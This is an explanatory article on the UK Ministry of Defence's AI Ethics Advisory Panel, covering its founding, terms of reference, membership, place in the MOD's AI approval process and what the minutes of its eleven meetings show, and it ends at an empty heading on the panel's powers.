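# The UK Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel: founding, terms of reference and role

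## Why the Ministry of Defence set up the panel

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel was a group of outside experts and defence officials that advised the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) on the ethics of military artificial intelligence. It first met on 1 March 2021, and the last meeting recorded in the MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) was on 3 December 2025. The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the MOD had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

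The panel was non-statutory, meaning that no Act of Parliament created it, gave it powers or protected it from closure. The department could therefore change its chair, remit or membership, or stop calling meetings. The panel also did not belong to a recognised class of public body, and *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence policy statement that contains the department's five ethical principles for AI, calls it "an informal advisory board". The MOD can close even advisory bodies that do belong to such a class. In *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026), a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, it reported closing one of them, its scientific committee on the medical effects of less lethal weapons, because a review had concluded that the department no longer needed the advice.

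Two senior officials chaired the panel in its first year. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant, chaired the first meeting. He told members that he would soon leave to become National Security Adviser, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minutes of 1 March 2021. By the third meeting, the chair was Laurence Lee, the Second Permanent Secretary, who is the Permanent Secretary's deputy. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minutes of 7 October 2021 describe his position as overall lead for AI ethics policy as new.

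The everyday work fell to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), the Ministry of Defence team that sets policy frameworks for the development, adoption and use of AI. The DAU drafted the ethical principles that the panel was to examine and criticise. It was also the panel's secretariat, so it supplied members with their papers.

### From the 2018 review to the first meeting

At the panel's first meeting, Dr Chris Moore-Bick, the MOD's head of defence science and technology policy, traced the work back three years to the National Security Capability Review of 2018. He said the review had identified the rapid growth of AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue for defence.

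The published review gives AI much less weight than that. The Cabinet Office's *National Security Capability Review* (2018) covers subjects from counter-terrorism to overseas aid, and its chapter on defence mentions AI once, at the end of a box on innovative technology, as a subject of experiments on "opportunities and threats". Elsewhere it lists autonomous systems among the technologies that were changing the security environment. The chapter on the economy discusses AI at more length, as a source of growth. The phrase "major strategic issue" appears not in the review but in the panel's terms of reference, which set out its purpose and rules. There the MOD presents the judgement as its own and does not mention the review. The review drew on twelve separate projects, one of them on defence, and Moore-Bick may have had unpublished work in mind.

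The review did announce £9 million for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which would later help create the panel. The CDEI was to advise the government on ethical, safe and innovative uses of data and AI. Its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), which covers its first two years of work, reported that it had grown from 3 staff to 46. The centre had begun with large policy studies on online targeting and bias in algorithms. By 2021 it was also helping particular public bodies, including Police Scotland and the MOD, with their own rules.

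The MOD and the CDEI started with a consultation. By March 2021, Moore-Bick told the panel, defence had spent over a year consulting more than 120 people from more than 80 organisations across defence, academia, industry and civil society. The Ministry of Defence later said that the consultation used desk research, individual and group interviews, roundtables and workshops, and that participants included frontline military personnel and lawyers. The two bodies then tested the draft principles against hypothetical military uses of AI and the typical life of an AI system from development onwards. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by the CDEI, says the organisation also wanted to hear from critics of defence. In the CDEI's own workshops, experts invented possible futures for military AI and worked out how a government might best respond to each.

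According to the CDEI, this research pointed to an ethical framework that would build on existing military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and existing lines of accountability, and that would cover AI systems from procurement to deployment. Three workstreams followed:

- a set of ethical principles for defence;
- an ethics advisory panel, to give the MOD external advice and scrutiny;
- the application of the principles to all AI development and deployment in the MOD.

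When the panel first met, the consultation had already run for more than a year and the DAU had a full set of draft principles ready. Members went through the draft principle by principle at that meeting and could change the wording, but they did not choose the principles they started from. CDEI staff attended the first three meetings.

United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems were also part of the background. These weapons could identify, select and attack targets without suitable human involvement. Governments discuss them as a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UK opposes such weapons. It also doubts that states will agree on a technical definition of autonomy and prefers to build shared norms on how armed forces use these systems.

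Moore-Bick told the panel that the MOD's ethics work was linked to the Geneva talks but covered all possible uses of AI in defence. One member, Dr Merel Ekelhof, wanted the department to make this broad scope explicit, giving healthcare and logistics as examples, so that the debate would not be only about autonomous weapons. In its 2022 policy statement, the MOD wrote that the panel had taken no part in creating the department's policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. The panel therefore did not work on one of the most disputed questions in military AI while the department was settling its ethical principles.

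### The reasons the department gave

The Ministry of Defence set up the panel to help it tackle the ethical challenges of AI. In the terms of reference, the ministry gave four reasons for tackling them: to guide responsible innovation across defence, to demonstrate its values internationally, to retain the trust of its industry partners, and to reflect the values of citizens.

The first reason concerns the department's own conduct. The other three concern its relations with foreign states, suppliers and the public, and only the last comes close to the idea that the MOD is accountable to anyone for what it does. The 2022 policy statement gives the fears behind the list more openly. It warns that if the department ignored the risks, it could lose public consent, undermine its own ability to operate and encourage others to behave irresponsibly. Losing the goodwill of personnel, allies and companies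 could also slow innovation.

Lovegrove made a similar case in his opening remarks to the panel. He named three benefits of AI: faster decisions in warfare, a lighter mental load on personnel, and better protection of people from harm. Against these, the minutes record only that there were "real ethical challenges". He said the department had to meet these challenges to promote ethical AI abroad and keep society's trust, while balancing them against the needs of a complex global security environment. The 2022 statement gave a fuller list of dangers, including biased data, unpredictable behaviour, and a gap in responsibility between a system that makes recommendations and the commander who answers for the result.

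Government policy at the time favoured adopting AI. Between the panel's first two meetings, the government published its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. The chair opened the second meeting with the review, and the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record the promise of new money and an AI centre to speed up adoption. The 2022 statement promised to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, which it compared to electricity. It argued that planners of a major system would not begin by asking whether electricity made it irresponsible, but would deal with safety through design, manufacture and use.

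The founding papers offer mixed evidence on whether the MOD wanted the panel mainly to make adopting AI respectable. They treat ethics largely as a condition of using AI successfully, which gives that reading some support, but they also contain promises that are hard to square with it. Lovegrove called the panel "a permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny". Moore-Bick asked members to give honest and open advice, challenge policy documents, and raise their own topics for defence to consider. An organisation that wanted only an endorsement had no need to invite any of this. However, such an invitation is easy to make, and Moore-Bick told the same meeting that the panel would have no formal decision-making powers.

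The department also described the panel in two ways that do not quite fit together. One passage of the 2022 statement makes it part of the consultation on the principles, which would give it the temporary job of commenting on a draft. The annex on the panel makes it responsible for scrutinising the MOD's "ongoing approach" to responsible AI, which means checking later what the department did with the principles and having access to that work.

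### When the panel began

The published papers leave some doubt about when the panel was founded. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) says on GOV.UK, the government's website, that it established the panel in 2021. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), an MOD report on responsible AI across its organisations, gives the same year. However, the name of the MOD's file of the terms of reference includes the date 6 April 2020, almost eleven months before the panel first met.

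Nothing confirms the 2020 date. The terms themselves are undated. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), which published panel papers the group had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, lists the terms under the same day, but the group received the document from the MOD and probably copied the department's label. The minutes of the first meeting explain the panel's purpose but do not mention any terms of reference.

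The MOD wrote that it "will convene" a panel, which suggests a draft from before March 2021, when the panel began work. It also named the Permanent Secretary as chair, an arrangement that had ended by October 2021. April 2020 is therefore possible, but it would be early, because the consultation had begun only in the first weeks of 2020 or somewhat before, and the CDEI placed the idea of a panel after its initial research. The label could also be a slip for 6 April 2021, but the panel had held its second meeting eleven days before that, so "will convene" would be odd. The 2020 date is best treated as the unconfirmed date of a draft.

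### How the panel became public

The MOD did not announce that the panel existed for more than a year. Moore-Bick told the first meeting that the department would disclose the panel's existence and membership at a date not yet decided, and would consult members first. In July 2021 the CDEI said publicly that it was helping the MOD to develop ethical principles for AI. It did not mention the panel, although its staff had sat in on both meetings held by then.

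The DAU told the panel's third meeting that the MOD intended to publish its approach to safe and responsible AI in the week beginning 18 October 2021, and that the document would include the principles and reveal the panel's existence. Members discussed the importance of being open about their role in making policy and the need to publish their names. The DAU agreed to ensure that the document included them. It also reported that public and parliamentary interest in lethal autonomous weapons had grown, and agreed to review what the document would say about them.

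The policy statement was not published in October as planned. It came out with the Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022, nearly eight months after the planned week and fifteen months after the first meeting. Drone Wars UK later noted that the strategy had been postponed but gave no cause, and the October minutes show no sign that anyone expected a delay. One passage in the statement still refers readers to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021", a trace of the earlier timetable. The consultation figures may be another. The statement refers to "over 18 months" of consultation with "over 100" experts, and eighteen months from early 2020 leads to the autumn of 2021, when the MOD had first meant to publish. Moore-Bick had already counted more than a year and more than 120 people in March 2021. Neither the MOD nor the CDEI explained why the number of people went down.

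An annex to the statement gave the panel's purpose, advisory status and full membership, so the members got the disclosure they had asked for. The annex is the earliest announcement of the panel in the department's own publications, though an answer in Parliament or a press report may have revealed it before June 2022. It states that the panel had met three times and had played "a key role" in scrutinising the principles. By then the principles were final, and the public had received no official word of who was advising on them while they were in draft. The annex did not say what the members had advised or which of their objections the department had accepted.

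## What the terms of reference say and where the panel sat

The MOD did not publish the panel's terms of reference when it made the panel public in June 2022, as Drone Wars UK pointed out the following year. The department has since put them on GOV.UK. They are short, and on most points they leave the MOD free to use the panel as much or as little as it likes.

### Remit and powers

The panel's job was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on the principles, policies and frameworks relating to ethical AI in defence. According to the terms, the Ministry of Defence first wanted help with a set of ethical principles, a framework for putting them into practice, and suitable processes for governance and decisions. This is a wide remit on policy, since a member could object to the wording of a principle, a method of rating risk, or the rule on who approves a project.

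The panel's remit does not include individual AI systems. Members had no right to examine a particular drone or targeting tool, but officials could bring real projects to a meeting as examples, and they brought three in September 2023.

Under the terms, the panel also had no decision-making authority and was not a formal board in the MOD's governance structures. Its members therefore could not approve, delay or stop a policy, and officials did not have to submit policies or projects to it. Members had no right to call for papers, question a project team or receive a written reply to their advice.

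In the terms of reference, the MOD promised to share relevant outputs with members before publication, which gave them a chance to object while a text could still change. It did not commit to a notice period, and the promise does not clearly cover policies that it never meant to publish.

### Membership, papers and time

Membership was by invitation only, and the MOD committed to drawing members from AI, military ethics, the technology industry, human rights and defence. The terms set no length of service, no minimum number of outsiders and no procedure for appointing or removing anyone, so the MOD could invite a critic or leave one out without giving a reason.

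Four officials sat on the panel because of their posts: the Chief Scientific Adviser, the Director General for Security Policy, the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military strategy and operations, and the Director for Strategy. Outside members could therefore raise objections directly with people who ran policy and operations, but the terms make no provision for the outside members to meet without the officials.

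As secretariat, the DAU also kept the minutes. The team that drafted the ethics policy therefore chose most of what members read about it and wrote the record of their criticisms. Members could bring their own knowledge and suggest topics, but the terms give them no staff or budget to gather their own evidence.

Members were also expected to give only about two hours a quarter to meetings, or eight hours a year, and to comment on drafts in between where necessary. The secretariat had to send out papers at least 48 hours before each meeting. The MOD expected the panel to meet formally no more than once a quarter, with extra meetings if needed. Moore-Bick had told the first meeting to expect a regular quarterly cycle once the panel had settled down, but the terms set no minimum, so the department could hold far fewer meetings without breaching them.

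The MOD also expected members to share their contacts and networks so that its project team could reach more people in universities, companies and civil society.

### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

The terms make the panel's membership public but not its minutes, which outsiders could obtain only through a freedom of information request. The Ministry of Defence later decided to publish the minutes of future meetings, according to its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023) from the sixth meeting.

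External members could speak publicly about AI in defence in general terms. They could not reveal details of the panel's discussions beyond what the MOD had released, or pass on its papers without formal authorisation. Officials are unlikely to show unfinished policy to people who may publish it, which is the ordinary reason for such rules. Members could still criticise a policy once it was published. But a member who believed the department had ignored a serious warning could not disclose the warning, and while the minutes stayed unpublished, the MOD controlled whether anyone outside learned of a disagreement.

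Members had to declare conflicts of interest before taking part in any business, and the MOD promised to publish the declarations. The Permanent Secretary would decide whether a conflict ruled someone out. At the first meeting, Moore-Bick said that a member with a conflict might only need to leave for part of a discussion. These rules mattered because several members had working ties to defence. In September 2024, for instance, Professor David Whetham presented an AI ethics training tool to the panel. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm, had awarded his team at King's College London the contract to create it after a competition.

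### Who the members were

Fifteen people made up the panel at its first meeting, ten of them from outside the MOD. The Ministry of Defence minutes give their posts, which fall into these fields:

| Field | Outside members, March 2021 |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Peter Lee (University of Portsmouth), Mariarosaria Taddeo (Oxford Digital Ethics Lab), David Whetham (King's College London) |
| Law and armed conflict | Dapo Akande (University of Oxford) |
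| Autonomous systems research | Gopal Ramchurn (University of Southampton) |
| Industry | Nick Colosimo (BAE Systems), Tabitha Goldstaub (CognitionX), Darrell Jaya-Ratnam (DIEM Analytics) |
| Allied defence | Merel Ekelhof (US Joint AI Center) |
| Civil society | Richard Moyes (Article 36) |

The five officials were Lovegrove, as chair, and the holders of the four posts in the terms.

Universities supplied half of the outsiders. Moyes was the only one from a civil society group, and no outsider's listed post mentions human rights, although Akande's work on law and armed conflict is closely related. Some outsiders also worked in defence. Colosimo worked for one of the MOD's largest suppliers and Ekelhof for the American military's AI centre, though Ekelhof attended in a personal capacity. Goldstaub wanted still more military voices and asked for end users to join the discussion. Lt Gen Doug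 Chalmers, the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff on the panel, replied that end users should be more involved once the work moved from policy to implementation.

By January 2024 the balance had shifted slightly towards the department. The membership list from the Ministry of Defence (2024) has six officials and nine outsiders, all of whom had attended the first meeting. Akande, still a member in June 2022, had left, and none of the remaining outsiders had a listed post in law. The supporting officials included an MOD legal adviser. The Deputy Commander of Strategic Command had joined, and a director general had replaced the Director for Strategy.

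None of the five original officials remained, so the long-serving outsiders knew the history of the policy better than most of the officials they sat with. The department had also added no new outsiders to the list in almost three years.

### The chair and the route to ministers

Six people, all MOD officials, chaired the panel over its eleven recorded meetings. After Lovegrove, Dominic Wilson, the Director General for Security Policy, chaired the second meeting in an acting capacity. Laurence Lee followed as Second Permanent Secretary, and then Damian Parmenter. Paul Lincoln, a later Second Permanent Secretary, was chair by September 2023 and still chair at the tenth meeting, in February 2025. Professor Tim Dafforn, the Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the eleventh.

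The chair mattered more than on most committees because the panel could reach ministers only through the chair. Under the terms, the chair convened the panel, guided its discussions and was "ultimately" responsible for advice to ministers on AI ethics policy. Members advised the chair, but no rule required the chair to pass on what they said or to tell ministers when members disagreed with the department. The terms gave the panel no right to write to the Defence Secretary and no duty to report to Parliament.

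In its 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence made the Second Permanent Secretary the senior responsible owner for AI ethics. The same official was to "oversee and drive" AI activity across defence, jointly with the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff. This helped the panel, because its members could make their case in person to the official in charge of the policy. But the official who received their warnings also had the job of getting AI adopted.

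In the statement's section on governance, the MOD promised "independent" technical advice and review from another body, the Defence Science Expert Committee. The section said only that the AI Ethics Advisory Panel would advise the Second Permanent Secretary, without calling the panel or its advice independent.

Dafforn told the December 2025 meeting that he was covering for the Director General Transformation. The Ministry of Defence minutes record Moore-Bick's explanation that the main changes under Defence Reform, a reorganisation of the department, had taken effect, but that many working relationships were still unclear, including who would chair the panel. The Ministry of Defence page on GOV.UK still named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair.

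A director general ranks below a second permanent secretary, so a permanent move would have put the panel one step further from ministers. It would also have separated the panel from the official who, under the MOD's rules on AI, approves the riskiest projects.

### The bodies that decide

Those rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the department's binding internal directive on responsible AI. The Ministry of Defence published the first part as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. The directive covers uses from object recognition in surveillance to language models in human resources, but excludes uses such as predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools.

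The MOD declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argued that compliance depends more on how a system does something than on what it does, and that most concepts could probably be delivered ethically if teams followed the process. The important ethical decisions are therefore made case by case as projects move through approval, and several groups share responsibility for them.

Project teams carry out the first checks. Above them, each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the policy. Eighteen were in post by September 2024. The Ministry of Defence report of October 2025 names seventeen organisations, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, and does not explain the difference. The officers make sure their organisations have the right processes, training and ways to escalate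 serious risks. They do not build, test, certify or deploy AI systems themselves.

Every year the executive board of each main organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The directive does not require anyone to send these statements to the panel. Some of the senior officers attended the panel's February 2025 meeting as observers, to improve their own knowledge of AI, according to the Ministry of Defence minutes.

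The Second Permanent Secretary also chaired the AI Delivery Group, which the DAU had set up by September 2023 to advance the AI strategy. While Lincoln held the post, he chaired both the group that pushed adoption and the panel that advised on ethics, and he also approved the most dangerous projects.

New weapons go through a separate legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which Moyes's organisation takes its name. The article requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The panel had no part in these reviews. Its members could argue that a lawful use of AI was still wrong, but only as advice.

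### A high-risk project, step by step

Suppose that the Army wants software to pick out military vehicles in drone footage and suggest targets to a commander.

At the start, the team must identify its Responsible AI Senior Officer, take legal advice and assess the ethical risks. Dstl built a toolkit for the assessment and showed it to the panel in September 2024. In the first stage, the team works through a five-question template, question sheets based on the ethical principles, and a library of use cases. It records the benefits, the risks and ways to reduce those risks. In the second stage, if the project scores medium or higher, the team should consult relevant experts and the people the project affects. Projects that score high or very high need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts.

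The team then gives the project an overall rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. This rating counts residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when safeguards are in place and working. Software that sometimes mistakes a bus for a troop carrier might be a severe risk if its output went straight to a commander. If an analyst checked every detection and the software ran only in conditions where the Army had tested it, the team might argue for a lower rating. The outcome matters because it determines who approves the project:

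| Residual ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |

If the risk stays severe, the team must refer the project to the DAU and notify the Defence AI Centre, the MOD's technical hub for AI. The Second Permanent Secretary then approves or rejects the project, or in an exceptional case passes it to ministers. If the software counts as a new means or method of warfare, lawyers must also review it. After approval, the team has to repeat the assessment whenever a material change alters the risk. If severe harm occurs, the MOD must halt the system safely until it can manage the risk.

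No step in this sequence requires the panel's consent or opinion. The approval table and the directive's paragraphs on risk assessment and governance omit the panel. Officials handle the process from beginning to end. The MOD wrote that this process would assure ministers, "and thereby" Parliament, that the department's use of AI was safe and responsible.

The panel could still have become involved in two ways. The toolkit's "ethics experts" might have included panel members, but when Dstl presented the toolkit, the discussion turned to how the MOD would find the necessary expertise, which suggests that nobody had assigned the panel members this task. The Second Permanent Secretary could also have asked the panel about a difficult case while he chaired it, but he was not obliged to, and a body designed to meet at most quarterly would have been poorly suited to urgent projects.

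The directive does provide for an independent check on ethics, but at the level of individual projects. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The ethics manager can be someone who already holds another job in the organisation, such as a safety manager, if they are competent and sufficiently independent.

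The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit, could give the panel a role. It is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl. It is unlikely to give the panel a veto, because the MOD reserves compulsory direction for the first part and uses the second for guidance. Practice may also be looser than the published rules. In the directive's cover note, the MOD called many of its requirements an "aiming point" and told organisations that could not yet meet them to plan a route to compliance.

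The panel had more chance to influence how the approval system worked than to intervene in a case, though here too officials chose what to consult it on. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, officials told members at the May 2024 meeting that they were not taking comments on the text of the directive's first part "now", and asked instead for advice on putting it into practice. Four months later, the discussion of the toolkit produced suggestions to add a way to collect users' feedback and to reduce the number of options in the second stage.

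## What the minutes of eleven meetings show

The MOD has published minutes of all eleven recorded meetings, and they are the best evidence of what the panel did. The DAU, the panel's secretariat, wrote them. Each set runs to a few pages and lists the points members raised, sometimes with actions for officials. The minutes seldom record what the department did as a result.

The minutes of the first meeting mark most comments with initials, so readers can tell whether a campaigner or a general made them. The MOD blacked out parts of the first five sets. The redactions are heaviest in the April 2023 minutes, where they cover almost all of a draft policy paper and most of the discussion. Later minutes have no redactions, but they rarely attribute comments to anyone, and the secretariat wrote them knowing the public would read them. A dispute between members may appear in them only as two adjacent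 bullet points.

### How often the panel met

The dates in the minutes give a slower rhythm than the quarterly cycle that Moore-Bick had announced:

| Meeting | Days since the previous one | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | – | Draft ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | 25 | Revised principles and possible uses of AI |
| 7 October 2021 | 195 | Putting the principles into practice |
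| 5 July 2022 | 271 | Launch of the policy; the panel's future role |
| 19 April 2023 | 288 | Draft implementation paper; a method for interpreting the principles |
| 15 September 2023 | 149 | Three MOD AI projects |
| 25 January 2024 | 132 | Battlefield triage; the panel's future |
| 24 May 2024 | 120 | Applying JSP 936; urgent procurement |
| 26 September 2024 | 125 | Ethics training tool; risk toolkit |
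| 19 February 2025 | 146 | Agentic AI |
| 3 December 2025 | 287 | Policy refresh; AI support for targeting |

The mean gap between meetings is about 174 days, nearly twice the length of a quarter, and after March 2021 every gap was longer than a quarter. A quarterly cycle over the same period would have produced about twenty meetings. On GOV.UK, the Ministry of Defence says the panel met "several times a year". It met three times in both 2021 and 2024, but only once in 2022. At roughly two hours each, the eleven meetings gave outside members a little over twenty hours with officials in almost five years.

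The panel also met later than planned. At its second meeting, it scheduled the next for 5 July 2021, but it did not meet until October. It then agreed to reconvene early in the new year, but did not meet again until July 2022, after the MOD had published the principles. Members therefore held no meeting in the eight months before publication, although they may have commented in writing.

Drone Wars UK concluded from the first five meetings that the MOD's commitment was slowly waning. The next five meetings support that conclusion less well, because the panel met every four or five months from April 2023 to February 2025. The long gap that followed coincided with the Strategic Defence Review and the MOD's reorganisation.

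Attendance was uneven. Peter Lee and Taddeo came to every meeting. Akande, the outside member with the closest ties to the law of armed conflict, is listed as attending only the two meetings in March 2021.

### How the five principles changed

The minutes record the headings and a few phrases of the draft that the DAU brought to the first meeting. The final text is in the 2022 policy statement.

| Draft, March 2021 | Published, June 2022 | What the published principle requires |
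|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Human-Centricity | Teams assess the good and bad effects of AI on people throughout a system's life |
| Accountability | Responsibility | Humans remain responsible, with clear accountability and clear means of control |
| Explainability and Understanding | Understanding | People understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role |
| Bias and Harm Mitigation | Bias and Harm Mitigation | Those responsible act to reduce unexpected or unintended bias and harm |
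| Reliability | Reliability | Systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |

The second principle shows the closest match between advice and outcome. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, Taddeo told the first meeting that responsibility and accountability are different concepts and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. The published principle has the new name and puts the two ideas in that order. It requires people to establish human responsibility for a system, thereby ensuring accountability for its outcomes. It also describes humans as "unique moral agents".

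The first principle changed in several ways members had discussed. Taddeo thought the language of humanity was uncontroversial and could distract from the wide range of uses the principles had to cover. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam objected that it overlapped with international humanitarian law, where humanity is already a core principle. Akande saw no problem with the overlap, as long as the MOD's standard did not end up lower than the law's. The published version drops the name "humanity", and its preamble states that the principles do not affect existing legal obligations, which partly meets both views on the overlap.

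According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, members at the second meeting also discussed whether this principle should take account of environmental damage, and whether there might be an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI if doing so would demonstrably lead to better outcomes. The 2022 text includes environmental effects and a weaker form of the obligation, a possible "strong ethical case" for using AI.

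The panel's effect on the other three principles is harder to see. The word "Explainability" disappeared from the third, but the DAU had asked the panel at its first meeting which of the two terms set the higher bar, and the only readable comment on that principle is about something else. Moyes wanted a wider idea of harm in the fourth. The published version covers harms ranging from loss of privacy to unintended military harm, but it excludes those "already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks", which leaves out much of the ordinary damage of war. Jaya-Ratnam advised against including trust in the reliability principle because it is hard to measure. The final text mentions trust only as something that personnel can build.

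The wording of the fifth principle also differs, without explanation, between the MOD's policy and a summary the CDEI published the same day. The summary says systems must be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure", but the policy omits "safe". The CDEI may have worked from an earlier draft, in which case someone removed the word late in the drafting, but the minutes contain no discussion of it.

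Some clear advice had no effect. Moyes wanted separate principles for accountability and control. Ekelhof agreed, though she doubted that control was a relevant concept outside weapons systems. Twenty-five days later, the DAU's revised draft still put human control under the second principle, where it stayed. The published text requires teams to define how humans exercise control but lets the level of control vary with the context. A separate principle would have made control something to assess on its own.

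Moyes also asked the MOD to make clear where the principles referred to weapons and where to general uses. Lovegrove asked for a taxonomy for systems with physical ("kinetic") effects and repeated the request in his closing remarks. The published principles apply to everything from "battlespace to back office" and contain no such taxonomy. The policy statement deals with autonomous weapons in a separate annex.

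A match between a comment and the final text does not prove that the comment caused the change. The MOD and the CDEI had consulted more than 100 other people, some of whom probably made the same points, and the CDEI wanted the framework to harmonise with those of allies. For example, Ekelhof asked for a reference to the whole lifecycle of a system. The MOD's text mentions the lifecycle repeatedly, but the CDEI's research had also recommended covering it.

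It is also unclear when the first principle was renamed and who proposed the new name. The principle was still called Humanity at the second meeting. At the third, according to the Ministry of Defence minutes, the DAU reported only "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments. Either the DAU considered the new name a minor change, or the name came later or from someone else. The written comments and successive drafts could settle much of this, but the MOD did not publish them with the minutes.

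The department says on GOV.UK that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles. The minutes support a weaker claim, since all five principles in the officials' draft survived in their original order. The DAU did confirm, however, that members' comments changed some of the wording. The change most likely to be substantive is the new relationship between responsibility and accountability.

### From principles to projects

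At the third meeting, members said that the MOD needed to check whether current AI projects were following the principles. Nine months later, Jaya-Ratnam said that policy was lagging behind practice. Members disagreed about what kind of guidance would help. Colosimo suggested a matrix that would produce a "heatmap of compliance" across a system's lifecycle, while Taddeo preferred a less prescriptive method, with guidance on trade-offs.

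The Ministry of Defence minutes of that July 2022 meeting also attribute to Whetham the view that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles that don't obstruct unethical conduct would be pointless. The minute is too brief to show whether Whetham meant that principles should never stop a project or only that staff would resist them if they looked like a burden.

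In April 2023, Moyes said there was still no clear sense of direction, and that concrete case studies could help. Jaya-Ratnam also wanted practical examples, and pointed out that a system could meet every safety requirement and still be used unethically.

Officials brought examples to the next meeting. The CDEI and the DAU had held workshops with three MOD teams, which worked on:

- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
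- AI and automation for command and control;
- an exploratory tool to predict the future redeployment of service personnel.

The CDEI reported that all three teams took ethical risks very seriously and wanted AI to help operators make better decisions, without replacing the operators. Existing MOD processes covered some of the principles well, while others needed specific attention. The minutes do not identify which. The CDEI recommended guidance on when to consider ethics during development, standard documentation for models and datasets, and ethical terms in supplier relationships.

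Members thought workshops could do more than checklists alone to guard against "ethics washing", where an organisation advertises its principles without changing its conduct. They warned that knowledge of risks could disappear when a project passed from developers to operational users. This scrutiny was limited because members heard a summary of what the teams had told the CDEI, which had helped to write the principles, and the minutes record no inspection of a system or its test results.

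The panel's advice had a traceable effect here. At the January 2024 meeting, Lincoln told members that the department was continuing to work with project teams "as recommended by the panel" and was building a repository of case studies, according to the minutes (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, 2024).

In January a panel member, Peter Lee, presented a case study on ATRACT, a three-year project at four universities to develop drones that help frontline medics decide whom to treat in the first ten minutes after an injury. The team had written an ethics checklist, which it would complete at regular intervals. The published *ATRACT Project Artificial Intelligence Ethics Checklist* (2025) follows the MOD's five principles almost heading for heading, so at least one research team outside the department has used them. Members discussed automation bias (the tendency to accept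 a machine's output too readily) and how the system would fit with humanitarian law on the treatment of the wounded. ATRACT was publicly funded academic research, so discussing it did not expose one of the MOD's own programmes to criticism.

In May 2024, the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency described how they were applying JSP 936. Officials then asked how urgent capability requirements, the MOD's fast route for buying equipment needed for operations, should change if the equipment contained AI, given the tension between speed and assurance.

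The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes of the May meeting, records differing views on shorter testing. One was that it makes it harder to quantify how predictable a system is, and that the MOD might have to compensate by making the system more explainable. Another was that trading robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable. Under the first view, less evidence about performance would be acceptable if operators could understand the system better. The minutes do not record which view prevailed. Only five of the nine outside members attended, and Moyes, Whetham, Ekelhof and Goldstaub were absent.

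The meeting of February 2025 covered agentic AI, meaning systems that act towards a goal with some independence instead of only responding to a prompt. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, Steven Meers of Dstl, and Colosimo introduced the topic. Meers saw uses in command and control and in logistics, and named the loss of human skills among the risks. Colosimo argued that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk, and that engineers could limit it with independent safeguards and checks while a system runs. He thought this would be easier for physical swarms than for cyber operations.

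Members added that every extra agent creates more points of failure, and that people need training to disagree with an agent. They also wanted tests designed for defence, because current benchmarks did not adequately measure how humans and machines work together. Lincoln had asked when MOD policy would need to set new permissions for such systems, but the minutes contain no direct answer. They record a promise to show members, at the next meeting, an analysis of the annual assurance statements from defence organisations. The analysis would have given members evidence from across the department, but the December minutes do not mention it.

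At the December meeting, officials asked for ideas on updating the 2022 policy. Members wanted it to address agentic AI, cyber security and the ethical risks of not using AI. They criticised the Strategic Defence Review for saying too little about the MOD's responsibility to shape law and norms on military AI.

Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute then spoke about AI that supports targeting decisions. Such a system can present a civilian as a fighter, but Blanchard said that harm follows only if a person accepts the error and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. The discussion also raised the concerns that systems used well before a targeting decision can influence it invisibly, and that human oversight could become secondary if legal and ethical checks gradually adapted to suit machines.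 No earlier minutes list AI in targeting as an agenda item, although the blacked-out passages may include some discussion of it.

Members' suggestions did not always reach the agenda. In September 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence minutes, Lee suggested a session on public perceptions of autonomous weapons and human dignity, but neither of the next two meetings included one.

In December 2025, members told the MOD that it could make more time for the panel by holding more frequent meetings. According to the MOD's minutes, the secretariat agreed to draw up a forward plan, but no later meeting is on record.

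### The debate on powers

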